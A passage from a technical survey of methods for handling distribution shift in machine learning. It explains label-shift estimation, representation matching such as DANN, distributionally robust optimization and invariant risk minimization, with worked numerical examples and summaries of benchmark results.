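Adjusting the predictions this way avoids the problem that the weights lose their effect as training continues, but it requires accurate probabilities from the model. Lipton and colleagues instead retrained their networks with the weights, for ten passes through the data. Byrd and Lipton found that some networks need up to 200 passes before their test accuracy settles, so part of the benefit may have depended on stopping early.

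The classifier can be inaccurate and even biased, but every class in the target must also occur in the source, and the confusion matrix must be invertible. For two classes, this means that the classifier flags the ill and the well at different rates. The closer these rates are, the less reliable the estimate. In the example, one divides by 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, so a three-point error in the share of positive tests becomes a five-point error in the share of ill people. If the test were positive for 50% of the ill and 45% of the well, a one-point error would become a 20-point error. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) compares the confusion-matrix method with maximum likelihood, which treats the model's predicted probabilities as the true ones.

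The greater risk is that the assumption is false. If the change in the example is actually a covariate shift, 35% of the target is ill, but the calculation still gives 10%. The error is apparent only when the answer is impossible, such as the negative share that would result if fewer than 30% of people tested positive. The method also fails when the definition of the outcome changes, as the definition of sepsis seems to have done between Epic's data and Michigan's. Adjusting the overall frequency of sepsis would not have reconciled the two definitions.

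### Matching representations

Importance weighting helps little with raw photographs, because hardly any target image occurs in the source. Representation matching is meant to remove the differences between source and target that do not matter for the task. A network g turns each input X into a list of numbers Z = g(X), called a representation, and a classifier predicts Y from Z. Researchers train g so that Z has the same distribution in the source and the target, hoping that the classifier will then work equally well on both.

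The theory behind this comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. They proved that every classifier h in a class H satisfies

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d + λ,

where ε_S and ε_T are its source and target errors. The divergence d measures how different the inputs look to classifiers in H. To calculate it, take any two classifiers in H and compare how often they disagree in the source and in the target. Then d is twice the largest difference that any pair produces. The joint error λ is the lowest sum of source and target error that a single classifier in H can achieve.

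To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier with the lowest joint error. On the source, h and h* disagree at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*) of the time. On the target, their disagreement rate is at most ½ d higher. The target error of h is at most their disagreement rate on the target plus ε_T(h*), and adding the terms gives the bound.

One can estimate the divergence from unlabelled data by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. The worse the classifier does, the smaller the divergence. The joint error, however, depends on target labels. With finite samples, the bound also includes a term for sampling error. For a class with a VC dimension (a measure of flexibility) of 1,000, and 100,000 unlabelled records from each distribution, this term is about 2, even though an error rate cannot exceed 1. For large networks, the bound can therefore guide the design of methods but does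 not provide a usable guarantee.

*Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) turned the bound into a training method, usually called DANN. One part of the network predicts the outcome from Z, and another, the discriminator, predicts whether Z came from the source or the target. During training, an added step multiplies the discriminator's corrections by −1 before they reach g. The discriminator gets better at telling source from target, while g changes to make that harder. If training works, source error and divergence both end up small.

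But the bound also contains λ, and matching can increase λ. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, give an example where the input x is a single number. In the source, x is uniform between −1 and 0, and the label is 1 if x is above −½. In the target, x is uniform between 1 and 2, and the label is 1 if x is below 1½. A classifier that predicts 1 between −½ and 1½ makes no errors in either. If g adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input, both distributions become uniform between 0 and 1. They match perfectly, but the label is now 1 above ½ in the source and below ½ in the target. Any classifier's source and target error rates then sum to 1, so a classifier that makes no errors on the source is always wrong on the target.

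A different g, mapping each target input to 2 − x instead, would have matched the distributions just as well and made the labels agree. Both versions have zero divergence and allow zero source error, so nothing DANN measures favours the one that makes the labels agree.

Matching also causes errors when outcome frequencies differ. Suppose 50% of people in the source are ill, but only 10% in the target. If Z has the same distribution in both, a classifier based on Z must label the same share of people ill in both, so its source and target error rates sum to at least 40%. If it makes no errors on the source, it misclassifies at least 40% of the target. Zhao and colleagues proved a lower bound of this kind that also covers imperfect matching. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) calls such matching algorithms "fundamentally flawed" when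 label frequencies differ. It proposes instead matching the distribution of Z within each class while allowing the class frequencies to change.

In experiments on digit images, Zhao and colleagues found that DANN's target accuracy rose steeply within ten iterations and then slowly declined, even as accuracy on the source training data kept improving. The decline fits the theory because the datasets had different label frequencies, though ordinary overfitting to the source could also have contributed. A user without target labels would not know when to stop training because they could not see the peak.

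Two other analyses reach similar conclusions. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) points out that a representation can match across domains by discarding information that the target task needs, which adds an error that can't be observed without target labels. Federici, Tomioka and Forré (2021), in *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts*, show that making a representation independent of where the data came from can increase outcome shift in Z, and that no single training objective is best for every problem.

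### What the impossibility theorems rule out

A small divergence and a small joint error together guarantee a low target error, even for ERM. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and colleagues proved that covariate shift cannot replace either condition. For any learning algorithm and any number of labelled source cases and unlabelled target cases, there is a task with covariate shift and a tiny divergence on which the algorithm's target error is at least one half, with a probability of at least one half. The same holds for covariate shift combined with a tiny joint error.

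They place many points at equal distances along a line. The source contains only the odd-numbered points, all labelled 0, and the target contains only the even-numbered ones. When the points are close together, simple classifiers cannot tell the two sets apart, so the divergence is very small. But the sets share no points, so the covariate shift assumption allows any labels in the target, including all 0 or all 1. Giving the even-numbered points a tiny probability in the source would technically restore overlap, but a realistic sample would still contain almost none of them.

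Reweighting backfires in their example only if there is an outcome shift, meaning that P(Y | X) differs between source and target. The classifiers must predict 1 below some cut-off and 0 above it. Source inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and all have the label 1 except for a band near the top. The target consists only of inputs above that band. ERM places the cut-off at the bottom of the band, and so predicts 0 throughout the target. If the target labels are 1, as they are for the same inputs in the source, ERM is always wrong there and reweighting is always right. If the outcome shifts so that they are 0, the reverse is true. The example is therefore no argument against weighting when P(Y | X) is stable and the overlap is good, though unlabelled data cannot show whether the target labels are 1 or 0.

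The theorems do not cover methods that use labelled target cases or make stronger assumptions. But in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples* (2012), Ben-David and Urner showed that even under very strong assumptions, the amount of data needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. They also found settings in which nearly all of those data can be unlabelled target records, which are usually much cheaper than labelled ones.

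### Tuning without target labels, and results on real shifts

These methods all have settings to choose, such as how strongly DANN matches the source and target. Accuracy on held-out source data is a poor guide to choosing them. Ordinary cross-validation is biased under covariate shift, and settings that do well on the source can make a model overconfident on the target (*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, 2026). Labelled target data would solve the problem, but You, Wang and colleagues ask in *Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2019) why anyone with such data would not train on them.

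One answer is to weight the validation cases by q(x)/p(x) as well. This makes the estimate of target error approximately unbiased, but only if the same assumptions of covariate shift and overlap hold. False assumptions distort both training and validation. Other researchers use rules of thumb. *XPASS-Vis* (2026), a dataset for predicting how much individual people like an image, tunes one matching method so that its main term makes up 70% to 90% of the matching loss. This keeps the terms in proportion but does not show that the target error is low. *SIMSHIFT* (2025), a benchmark of physical simulations, argues that researchers should evaluate each method together with the procedure for choosing its settings, because the choice affects the results so much.

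Good results for importance weighting also come mostly from artificial shifts. According to *Accelerated Dynamic Importance Weighting with Versatile Divergence-Minimizing Estimators* (2026), researchers usually evaluate it under controlled shifts, often with a small labelled sample from the target. Resampling a dataset by age or by class ensures that only the inputs or only the labels change. Real shifts may not meet that assumption, and the results from intensive care and from the August 2025 tabular comparison were less encouraging. Outcome shift is common in the tabular data, and weighting the inputs cannot correct it, however accurate the weights are.

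## Assuming the target lies near the training data

Importance weighting and representation matching both need inputs from the target. A team that builds a sepsis model in 2015 has no records from 2019, and a company that sells to hundreds of hospitals cannot sample all of them in advance. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) needs no target data. It assumes the target lies within a chosen distance of the source and trains the model for the worst distribution within that distance. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* argues for this kind of preparation with the example of a company that predicts which customers will leave, because the data such a model will face are often unavailable during development.

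### The worst case over a set of distributions

ERM minimizes the average loss on P. DRO instead solves

min_f max_{Q in A} E_Q[ℓ(f(X), Y)],

where A is the ambiguity set, the set of distributions the researcher wants to be prepared for. Researchers often describe this as a game. For each model f, an imaginary adversary picks the distribution in A on which f has the highest average loss, and training looks for the model whose highest loss is lowest. If the target belongs to A, the model's target loss cannot exceed this worst case. The guarantee is only as good as the choice of A, though, and nothing in the source data shows whether the target is in it.

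The most studied ambiguity sets let the adversary reweight the source cases. Let r(x, y) = q(x, y)/p(x, y) be the weight on a case. An f-divergence ball contains all weights that average 1 and satisfy

E_P[φ(r)] ≤ δ,

where φ is a convex function with φ(1) = 0 and δ is the radius. (The name uses f for this function, but here f is the model.) Choosing φ(r) = r log r gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and φ(r) = (r − 1)² gives the Pearson, or chi-squared, divergence. According to *Unifying Distributionally Robust Optimization via Optimal Transport Theory* (2023), such sets are a natural choice for someone who doubts the probabilities in the baseline model.

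These weights look like importance weights, but the adversary chooses them without comparing the source with the target. They depend on the outcome as well as the inputs, so the ball includes outcome shifts. Since reweighting cannot create new cases, the ball contains no inputs that the source lacks.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) caps each weight. If the cap is 5, the adversary does the most harm by giving a weight of 5 to the 20% of cases with the highest losses and 0 to the others. CVaR is then the mean loss of the worst 20%. No subpopulation that makes up at least 20% of the source can have a higher mean loss, so CVaR appeals to a researcher who worries about a minority but does not know who belongs to it.

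A Wasserstein ball lets the adversary move cases instead. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that cases must move to turn one into the other. For blood pressure in mmHg, a radius of 1 allows the adversary to raise every reading by 1, or 5% of readings by 20. The shifted distribution may include readings that never occur in the source.

For a linear classifier with the logistic loss, if the labels stay fixed, the worst-case loss over the ball is the average training loss plus the radius times the size of the model's coefficients. Wasserstein DRO is then ERM with a penalty on large coefficients. The penalty protects against small changes in any direction, but it does not account for the direction in which a hospital's patients are likely to change.

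Group DRO uses groups the researcher defines in advance, such as age bands or hospitals, and trains the model to minimize the loss of the group with the highest average loss. The loss on any mixture of these groups is a weighted average of the group losses, so it never exceeds the worst group's loss.

Many other sets are possible. *DRO*, by Liu, Wang and colleagues, presents a software library that combines 14 formulations and nine types of model into 79 methods. Most of them also require the user to choose a radius or a fraction.

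### Mislabelled cases

The cases with the highest losses are often not a neglected minority but errors in the data. Suppose 10% of the source cases are mislabelled, 20% are correctly labelled cases from a minority, and 70% are everyone else. A researcher compares two models with these invented losses:

| | Share of source | Loss of model 1 | Loss of model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled | 10% | 1.0 | 0.7 |
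| Minority | 20% | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Everyone else | 70% | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Average (ERM) | | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| CVaR, worst 20% | | 0.75 | 0.65 |

For both models, the worst 20% consists of all the mislabelled cases and half of the minority. Mislabelled cases therefore get half of the total weight in CVaR, compared with a tenth in the average. Model 2 scores better on CVaR because it fits the wrong labels better, although it does worse on every correctly labelled case, including those in the minority. Without the mislabelled cases, the worst 20% would consist entirely of the minority, and model 1 would score better.

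Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) found in *DORO* that distributionally robust optimization (DRO) performed relatively poorly and gave very unstable results on large real datasets in which the target is a subpopulation of the source. They identified sensitivity to outliers as one direct cause. Their alternative, which discards a chosen fraction of cases, those with the highest losses, before computing the worst case, improved both performance and stability.

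In the example, discarding the worst 10% solves the problem because those are exactly the mislabelled cases. But if every label is correct and the minority makes up 20% of the data, the same rule discards half of the minority, and the minority's share of the weight in CVaR falls from 100% to 56%. A high loss alone does not distinguish a wrong label from a person whom the model serves badly. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) also shows that the filtering algorithm has no guarantee of convergence and can fail even at estimating a mean from data with outliers.

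Some ambiguity sets are so large that the worst case is useless. In a contamination set, the target is a mixture of the source and a small fraction ε of any distribution. If the loss has no upper limit, that fraction can lie where the loss is arbitrarily high. The worst case may then be infinite for every model, which leaves DRO no basis for choosing between them. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (Chen, Berrett and colleagues, 2026) keeps the worst case finite by learning from the data a region that contains most of the probability and building the set around it.

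### Why DRO can choose the same classifier as ERM

Reweighting has a further limitation in classification, even when every label is correct. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) proved in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* that if the loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, ranking classifiers by their worst-case error over an f-divergence ball gives the same order as ranking them by their ordinary error on the source. The classifier with the lowest worst-case error is therefore the one ERM would choose.

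The reason is that every mistake costs the same. The adversary can do harm only by moving weight from correct predictions to wrong ones, so the worst case depends on how many mistakes there are and not on who suffers them. For the Pearson divergence, a classifier with source error e has a worst-case error of

e + √(δ · e · (1 − e)),

until this reaches 100%.

In the example of the two diagnostic rules from the discussion of importance weighting, young people make up 80% of the source and 20% of the target. The Pearson divergence between the two is therefore 0.8 × (0.25 − 1)² + 0.2 × (4 − 1)² = 2.25, so a ball around the source must have a radius of at least 2.25 to include the target.

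| | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Error among the young | 10% | 25% |
| Error among the old | 30% | 15% |
| Source error | 14% | 23% |
| Target error | 26% | 17% |
| Worst case, any case reweighted | 66% | 86% |
| Worst case, only age groups reweighted | 26% | 25% |

With free reweighting, DRO chooses rule A, as ERM does, although rule B is better on the target. The guarantee holds, since 26% is below 66%, but it is of little use. A ball large enough to include the change in age also includes distributions in which errors within each age group are several times as common. If the adversary can change only the shares of the two age groups, the worst-case errors at the same radius are 26% for rule A and 25% for rule B, so DRO chooses rule B.

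Hu and colleagues' ranking result requires that the adversary can weight each case separately and that the worst-case error is below 100%. It also applies to the number of mistakes, whereas in practice people train classifiers on a smooth substitute such as cross-entropy. For common substitutes and a differentiable φ, Hu and colleagues proved that DRO still has a solution that makes the best possible predictions for the source, but this requires a model class that contains every function and exact knowledge of P.

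With limited models and finite data, DRO and ERM can produce different classifiers. For models with a single numerical output, Hu and colleagues showed that any solution DRO training can converge to is one that ERM could also converge to with a steeper loss, which reacts more strongly to examples with large losses. DRO therefore changes the classifier by giving more weight to outliers, which need not reduce errors on a shifted target. In regression, by contrast, people usually train and test with the same loss, such as squared error, so a steeper loss can make a model more robust if the data have no serious outliers.

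Hu and colleagues also compared the methods on eight datasets, using linear classifiers and a KL ball. DRO had a higher ordinary error than ERM on all eight. On handwritten digits, for example, the error was 11.5% for DRO and 10.0% for ERM. When they reweighted the classes in the test data as unfavourably as a fixed radius allowed, DRO had a lower error than ERM on only two datasets.

### Tests on census data

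The results on real shifts are similar. In the August 2025 version of *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, Liu and colleagues found that methods designed for robustness did no better than ordinary ones. They also compared the choices that go into DRO and found that the model class and the way of selecting hyperparameters (settings such as the depth of a tree) mattered more than the ambiguity set or its radius. In their original tests on WhyShift, DRO's accuracy varied greatly between configurations. Robust methods also lost a lot of accuracy when the researchers changed only the mix of ages, so outcome shift cannot be the whole explanation.

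Namkoong's 2024 talk, *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts*, gives more detail on an analysis of 10,000 DRO models. The analysis related accuracy in the target states to the model class (trees, linear models or neural networks), the type and radius of the ambiguity set, the share of the loss due to outcome shift, and whether validation used average or worst-case performance. The model class had by far the largest effect, and trees did best. The effect of the ambiguity set was inconsistent between the income and public health insurance prediction tasks. Even accuracy in the worst state, which is close to what DRO is designed to protect, did not improve reliably.

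Ensembles of trees usually fit census records better than linear models do, so their advantage probably has little to do with robustness. A robust linear model first has to close this gap in accuracy. A comparison of DRO with ERM is therefore informative only if both use the same kind of model. Users with tabular data may gain more by changing the model than by changing the objective.

Namkoong also compared the real target states with the worst-case distribution implied by a DRO model trained on California, which is a reweighting of the Californian records. The worst case did not resemble the real targets, and even a model trained on California had low accuracy on the reweighted records.

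This may be because the adversary prepares the model for noisier data, whereas real economies can differ in a consistent direction. Suppose 90% of college graduates and 10% of other people earn more than $50,000, and a model predicts accordingly, so that it is wrong for 10% of each group. With a Pearson radius of 0.5, the worst case raises the error rate in each group to 31%, so 69% of graduates and 31% of the others have high incomes. High incomes are now less common among graduates and about three times as common among the others, which makes education a weaker predictor. Between California and Puerto Rico, by contrast, the main change was that people with similar records tended to earn less in Puerto Rico.

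The worst-case distribution was of some use on the insurance task, where KL-DRO improved accuracy in the worst state. Training two kinds of tree ensemble on that distribution also raised the lowest accuracy among the 50 target states, but it considerably reduced overall accuracy across them. An agency that has to meet a minimum standard in every state might accept that trade-off, but one that wants to make as few mistakes as possible would not.

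All of this evidence comes from one research group, which mostly used US census data and favours studying the shift before choosing a method. However, Namkoong also helped to develop several forms of DRO. He criticises researchers for choosing ambiguity sets for mathematical convenience. He still considers DRO useful where a simple description covers the real shifts, as it may for differences between demographic groups.

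### Narrower ambiguity sets

Hu and colleagues blame the adversary's freedom to weight each case separately. Other researchers have proposed several ways to restrict that freedom, which require different amounts of information about the target.

**Known groups.** Hu and colleagues' own remedy assumes that only the shares of groups defined by the user will change. For the Pearson divergence and a moderate radius, the worst-case error is then

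average error + √δ · (standard deviation of the groups' errors).

This method penalizes a classifier for being much worse on some groups than on others, as in the last row of the table of diagnostic rules. In tests on the same eight datasets, with the classes as groups, its error under the least favourable mix of classes was lower than ERM's on seven and about equal on the eighth. On a dataset for predicting incomes, this worst-case error fell from 30.4% to 19.1%, while the ordinary error rose from 15.3% to 18.7%. The tests used the same groups and radius as the training, so the assumption was true by construction. They show that the method works when the groups are right, but not how often a user will choose the right ones.

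Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) found in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* that minimizing the worst group's training loss is not enough on its own for large networks, because they can fit every training case. When the average training loss is close to zero, so is the loss of every group, which leaves nothing for DRO to improve. The networks still did badly on new cases from some groups.

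Stopping training early or using a much stronger L2 penalty than usual solved this problem. Accuracy on the worst group rose by 10 to 40 percentage points on two image tasks and one language task, and average accuracy stayed high. A similar penalty had restored some of the effect of Byrd and Lipton's importance weights, for the same reason.

Group DRO requires no target data, but someone has to know which groups matter and record the group of each training case. Its guarantee covers only new mixtures of those groups. A model trained on Californians, grouped by age and sex, has no guarantee for Puerto Rico if people of the same age and sex earn less there.

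DRO sometimes helps without group labels. Namkoong's example is an auto-complete service that works less well for a minority of users. If those users leave, the next round of training data contains fewer of them, and the service gets even worse for those who remain. DRO can interrupt this cycle by keeping performance more even, so that the minority's share of users does not shrink. Here the target differs from the source mainly in its mix of users, and reweighting describes this kind of shift best. The data must still be fairly clean, or the worst cases may again be outliers.

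**Changes in the inputs only.** Marginal DRO lets the adversary reweight inputs but not outcomes. In the example of mislabelled cases, suppose one case in ten is mislabelled at random, both in the minority and among everyone else. The adversary can now select people by their inputs but cannot pick out those with wrong labels. Model 1's average loss is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.55 in the minority and 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.19 elsewhere. The worst 20% therefore comes entirely from the minority, and mislabelled cases have 10% of its weight instead of 50%.

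This approach also needs no target data, but it assumes covariate shift. Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022), in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, point out that the assumption fails when hospitals change their policy on laboratory tests. The average loss for an input is also harder to estimate than the loss on a single case, because most combinations of input values occur only once. In practice, one has to assume that similar people have similar average losses.

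Liu, Wu and colleagues attribute the excessive pessimism of distributionally robust optimization (DRO) partly to how it measures distance. Their geometric Wasserstein method lets probability move only smoothly between similar cases, along the regions where data lie. It aims to let similar difficult cases gain weight together while limiting how much an isolated, noisy point can gain.

The method uses no information from the target. Instead, it relies on a measure of similarity and assumes that noise is scattered. If one hospital's staff consistently mislabel a certain kind of scan, the errors form a cluster and look just like a difficult subpopulation. A minority whose recorded inputs have little in common may also look like noise.

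Thams and colleagues ask the researcher to name what could plausibly change in a known process, and by how much. In their main example, a model predicts a disease from a patient's age, whether a doctor ordered a laboratory test, and the result. A doctor's decision to order the test is itself evidence of disease, so the model may fail at a hospital with a different testing policy.

Suppose doctors test 80% of sick patients and 20% of healthy ones. An ambiguity set that allows any subgroup made up of 20% of the sick and 20% of the healthy includes the subgroup of untested sick patients and tested healthy ones. This represents an implausible hospital that tests every healthy patient and no sick ones. Thams and colleagues describe a similar case and instead limit how much the log-odds of being tested can change. If the log-odds can change by at most 1, the share of sick patients tested can fall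 only to about 60%, and the share of healthy patients tested can rise only to about 40%.

One method uses sets of plausible shifts to find the weaknesses of a finished model, not to train a new one. In an image task, its approximation found more damaging shifts than a reweighting method did, in far less time. The method needs only source data, but someone has to decide which shifts are plausible. For hospital data, that takes knowledge of how hospitals work, and a researcher who has seen testing rates at several hospitals can set the range much better than one who has to guess.

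**Variables that have shifted.** The most targeted sets use target data to decide what the adversary may change. In one of Namkoong's experiments, the task is to predict income, with people under 25 as the source and people 25 and over as the target. The researchers let DRO perturb only the inputs that differed most between age groups, and measured the worst accuracy across five-year age bands and a final group aged 75 and over.

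Another experiment used data from Nebraska to predict who has public health insurance in Louisiana. The relationship between income and insurance differed most between the two states, so the researchers built ambiguity sets around the outcome and a subset of the inputs. In both experiments, the results varied a lot with the variables selected. Choosing the variables well can therefore help, but a partly wrong choice may remove the benefit.

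*Uncertainty Sets for Distributionally Robust Bandits* (2025) reports more favourable results for a related problem, in which a system chooses actions and observes only the reward of the action it chose. Statistical tests detect which variables have shifted, and the ambiguity set covers changes in those variables, using a model of how the variables affect one another. The resulting sets gave more accurate performance estimates than traditional ones, especially for large shifts. The method finds the best policy only if the model is accurate enough.

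Targeted sets give up much of DRO's original advantage. Someone needs labelled records from Louisiana to find that the link between income and insurance differs there, and they could also train on those records or use them to choose between ordinary models. A targeted set is more useful when there are too few labelled records to train on, or when the records come from one state and the model will be used in others where the same relationship is likely to shift.

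## Assuming that some relationship holds in every environment

Distributionally robust optimization limits how far the target can be from the source. Another approach lets some features change by any amount but assumes that others keep the same relationship with the outcome. If the model uses only these stable features, outcome shift disappears. To find them, researchers compare environments, which are portions of the training data labelled by place, time or group (for example, by hospital).

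In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) illustrate the idea with photographs of cows and camels. Most of the cows stand on grass, so a model trained by ERM may learn to call any green landscape a cow, and then fail to recognize a cow on a beach. Grass is a spurious feature, because it predicts the outcome in the source but not reliably in the target. Suppose 80% of the cows stand on grass in one country's photographs and 90% in another's. The difference suggests that the link between cows and grass is unstable, while cows have the same shape in both countries. Shuffling the two collections together loses this information.

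### Invariant causal prediction

*Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) turned the comparison into a statistical method. It relies on the fact that an outcome still depends on its direct causes in the same way when other variables are changed, provided the process that produces the outcome is left alone. The method fits a regression on every subset of the inputs in each environment and keeps the subsets whose prediction errors have the same distribution in every environment. With high probability, the full set of direct causes is among them, so any input that all the kept subsets share is very likely a cause.

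An example from Arjovsky and colleagues has one cause and one effect. X₁ might be exposure to a toxin, Y the severity of the resulting disease, and X₂ a symptom:

Y = X₁ + noise with variance σ², X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1.

X₁ also has variance σ², which is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. The best linear predictions of Y are then as follows:

| Inputs used | Best weights, σ² = 10 | Best weights, σ² = 20 | Mean squared errors |
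|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 1 | 1 | 10 and 20 |
| X₂ | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.95 and 0.98 |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.09 and 0.91 | 0.05 and 0.95 | 0.91 and 0.95 |

Only the model that uses X₁ alone has the same weight in both environments. Its error does not depend on how the symptom behaves, whereas a model that uses X₂ can be wrong by any amount if a target hospital measures the symptom differently. But leaving out the symptom sacrifices a lot of accuracy, because it is by far the better predictor in both environments. The model that uses both inputs and fits the second environment best would outperform the model with X₁ alone until the noise in the symptom reached about 22 times its original variance.

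Invariant causal prediction would reject X₁ in this example, because the variance of the errors in predictions from X₁ doubles between the two environments. The method becomes slow with many inputs, because it tests subsets of them, and 30 inputs have more than a billion subsets. It also needs inputs that could plausibly be causes, which rules out single pixels.

### Invariant risk minimization

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) avoids these problems by learning a representation Φ(X) and asking only that the same classifier w be the best one for it in every environment. If Rₑ is the average loss in environment e, the objective is to

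minimize Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w,

subject to: w minimizes Rₑ(w′∘Φ) over all classifiers w′, for every training environment e.

For the usual losses, this means that cases with the same Φ(X) have the same average outcome in every environment. Representation matching, as in DANN, requires Φ(X) itself to have the same distribution in every environment. In the toxin example, matching would not keep X₁, because exposure varies more in one environment than in the other. Group DRO, which minimizes the loss of the worst environment, would not find the stable relationship either. Arjovsky and colleagues showed that this amounts to minimizing some weighted average of the environments' losses, and in this example minimizing any such average favours the symptom.

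The constraint is hard to work with because it contains a separate optimization problem for each environment. The practical version, IRMv1, lets Φ(X) be the prediction itself, fixes w at 1, and replaces the constraint with a penalty:

minimize Σₑ [Rₑ(Φ) + λ · (dRₑ(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)²] over Φ.

The derivative is zero if scaling all the predictions slightly up or down would not reduce the loss in environment e. For a model that uses only the symptom, the best weight is 0.95 in one environment and 0.98 in the other, so no single nonzero weight makes both derivatives zero. The only linear models that make both zero are the one that predicts Y = X₁ and the one that always predicts zero. The second has a higher loss, so the first term of the objective rules it out. The setting λ determines how much accuracy in the training environments the user gives up for stability.

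### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on a modified version of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They labelled the digits 0 to 4 as 0 and the digits 5 to 9 as 1, then flipped a quarter of the labels at random. Finally, they coloured each image red or green. The colour matched the label in 80% of images in one training environment and 90% in the other, but in only 10% of the test images.

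| Training method | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on images without colour | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible without colour | 75% | 75% |

ERM learned to use the colour and did much worse than chance when the correlation reversed. IRM came within about six points of a model that had no access to colour.

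Here the assumption is true by construction. The digit's shape predicts the label equally well in all three environments, and the only spurious feature varies in strength between the two training environments. The results also suggest that λ is hard to tune. ERM was almost 17 points more accurate than IRM in the training environments, so someone who chose λ by accuracy on held-out training data would set it close to zero and end up with ERM.

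### Too few environments

Two environments are enough to detect one spurious feature, but not always two, because their changes can cancel out. Suppose we score how strongly each feature indicates a cow, with zero meaning no information. Grass scores 1 in one country and 2 in another, while bright light scores 2 in the first and 1 in the second. Each feature is unstable, but their sum scores 3 in both countries, so it looks as reliable as the animal's shape. A third country where both features score 1 would show that the sum is also unstable, since it would score 2 there.

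Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, proved a general version of this for a model with normally distributed features and a linear representation. Except in degenerate cases, IRM finds the best predictor based on stable features only if there are more training environments than spurious features. Otherwise, some predictor that uses spurious features satisfies the constraint and has a lower training loss, so IRM selects it. More data from each environment would not help, because the theorem already assumes an infinite amount.

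This is discouraging for images and medical records, which may contain hundreds of spurious features but usually come from a handful of places. Arjovsky and colleagues also proved a guarantee that needs many environments, but they considered it pessimistic because two were often enough in their experiments. Those experiments had a simple structure, though, and Colored MNIST has more training environments than spurious features.

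IRM's problems are worse when the representation is nonlinear. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only stable features for inputs close to those in the training environments, and all features everywhere else. It uses only stable features on almost all of the training data, so its IRM penalty is close to zero. But in an environment far enough from the training ones, it makes nearly the same predictions as ERM, and if the spurious correlations are reversed there, it is almost always wrong. The same argument applies to several later alternatives to IRM, including one that penalizes differences in loss between environments.

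The proof shows only that such a predictor exists, and training might not find it. However, in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2022) found something similar in practice. Most of the algorithms tested on Colored MNIST failed because they became invariant only on the training environments.

### Missing labels and weak invariant relationships

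IRM also requires a label showing which environment each case comes from. Hospitals usually record this information, but large collections of text and images from the internet often have no useful equivalent. Splitting the data at random does not help, because both halves then have the same distribution.

Splitting the data by a recorded variable can even hide a stable relationship. Suppose that in every hospital, 40% of people with a certain risk factor fall ill. A researcher divides the patients by whether they later entered intensive care, which admits three quarters of the ill and a tenth of the well. Among people with the risk factor, 83% of those in intensive care are ill, compared with 16% of the others. The relationship seems to change between the two "environments", so an invariance method would reject the risk factor as a cause even though its relationship to illness is stable.

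Sometimes no stable relationship exists. In the earlier example of workers with identical census records, no function of the records has the same relationship with income in both places. Methods based on invariance therefore help little against outcome shifts caused by missing variables.

Even a stable relationship may predict poorly. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, give this as one of two reasons why ERM often beats invariance methods on realistic benchmarks. In their example, doctors want to predict skin cancer in a population with a different mix of skin tones. A model that uses only the causes of the disease is safe but ignores every symptom, including any that are just as informative in the new population. The second reason is that the available environments usually do not determine which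 features are stable.

### Comparisons with ordinary training

Domain generalization is the task of predicting well in new environments without any data from them. By 2020 many algorithms claimed to improve it, but their inventors had tested them on different datasets, with different networks and ways of choosing settings. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced a common testbed, DomainBed, with seven datasets, nine algorithms and three rules for choosing settings. Carefully implemented ERM matched the best results on all the datasets. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had both co-written the IRM paper, so they had no obvious reason to favour ERM. They also argued that an algorithm is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings, a problem that Colored MNIST illustrates.

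Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021) were somewhat more positive in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*. They trained more than 85,000 models with 19 methods on six image datasets, and varied the shift themselves. In some tests, a feature such as colour was correlated with the label in the source but not in the target. In others, certain values of the feature were rare or absent in the source. Many methods improved on ERM in some tests, but none was consistently the best.

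The largest gains came from pretraining on ImageNet and from augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images. Algorithms for domain generalization, including IRM and DANN, were rarely much better than simple augmentation. When the source contained a spurious correlation, the best method used a network trained to redraw an image with a different value of the correlated feature, for example turning a blue ellipse red. Like IRM, this method needs extra labels, in this case for the correlated feature. But it uses them to create combinations missing from the source, whereas IRM relies on the existing images to identify colour as unreliable.

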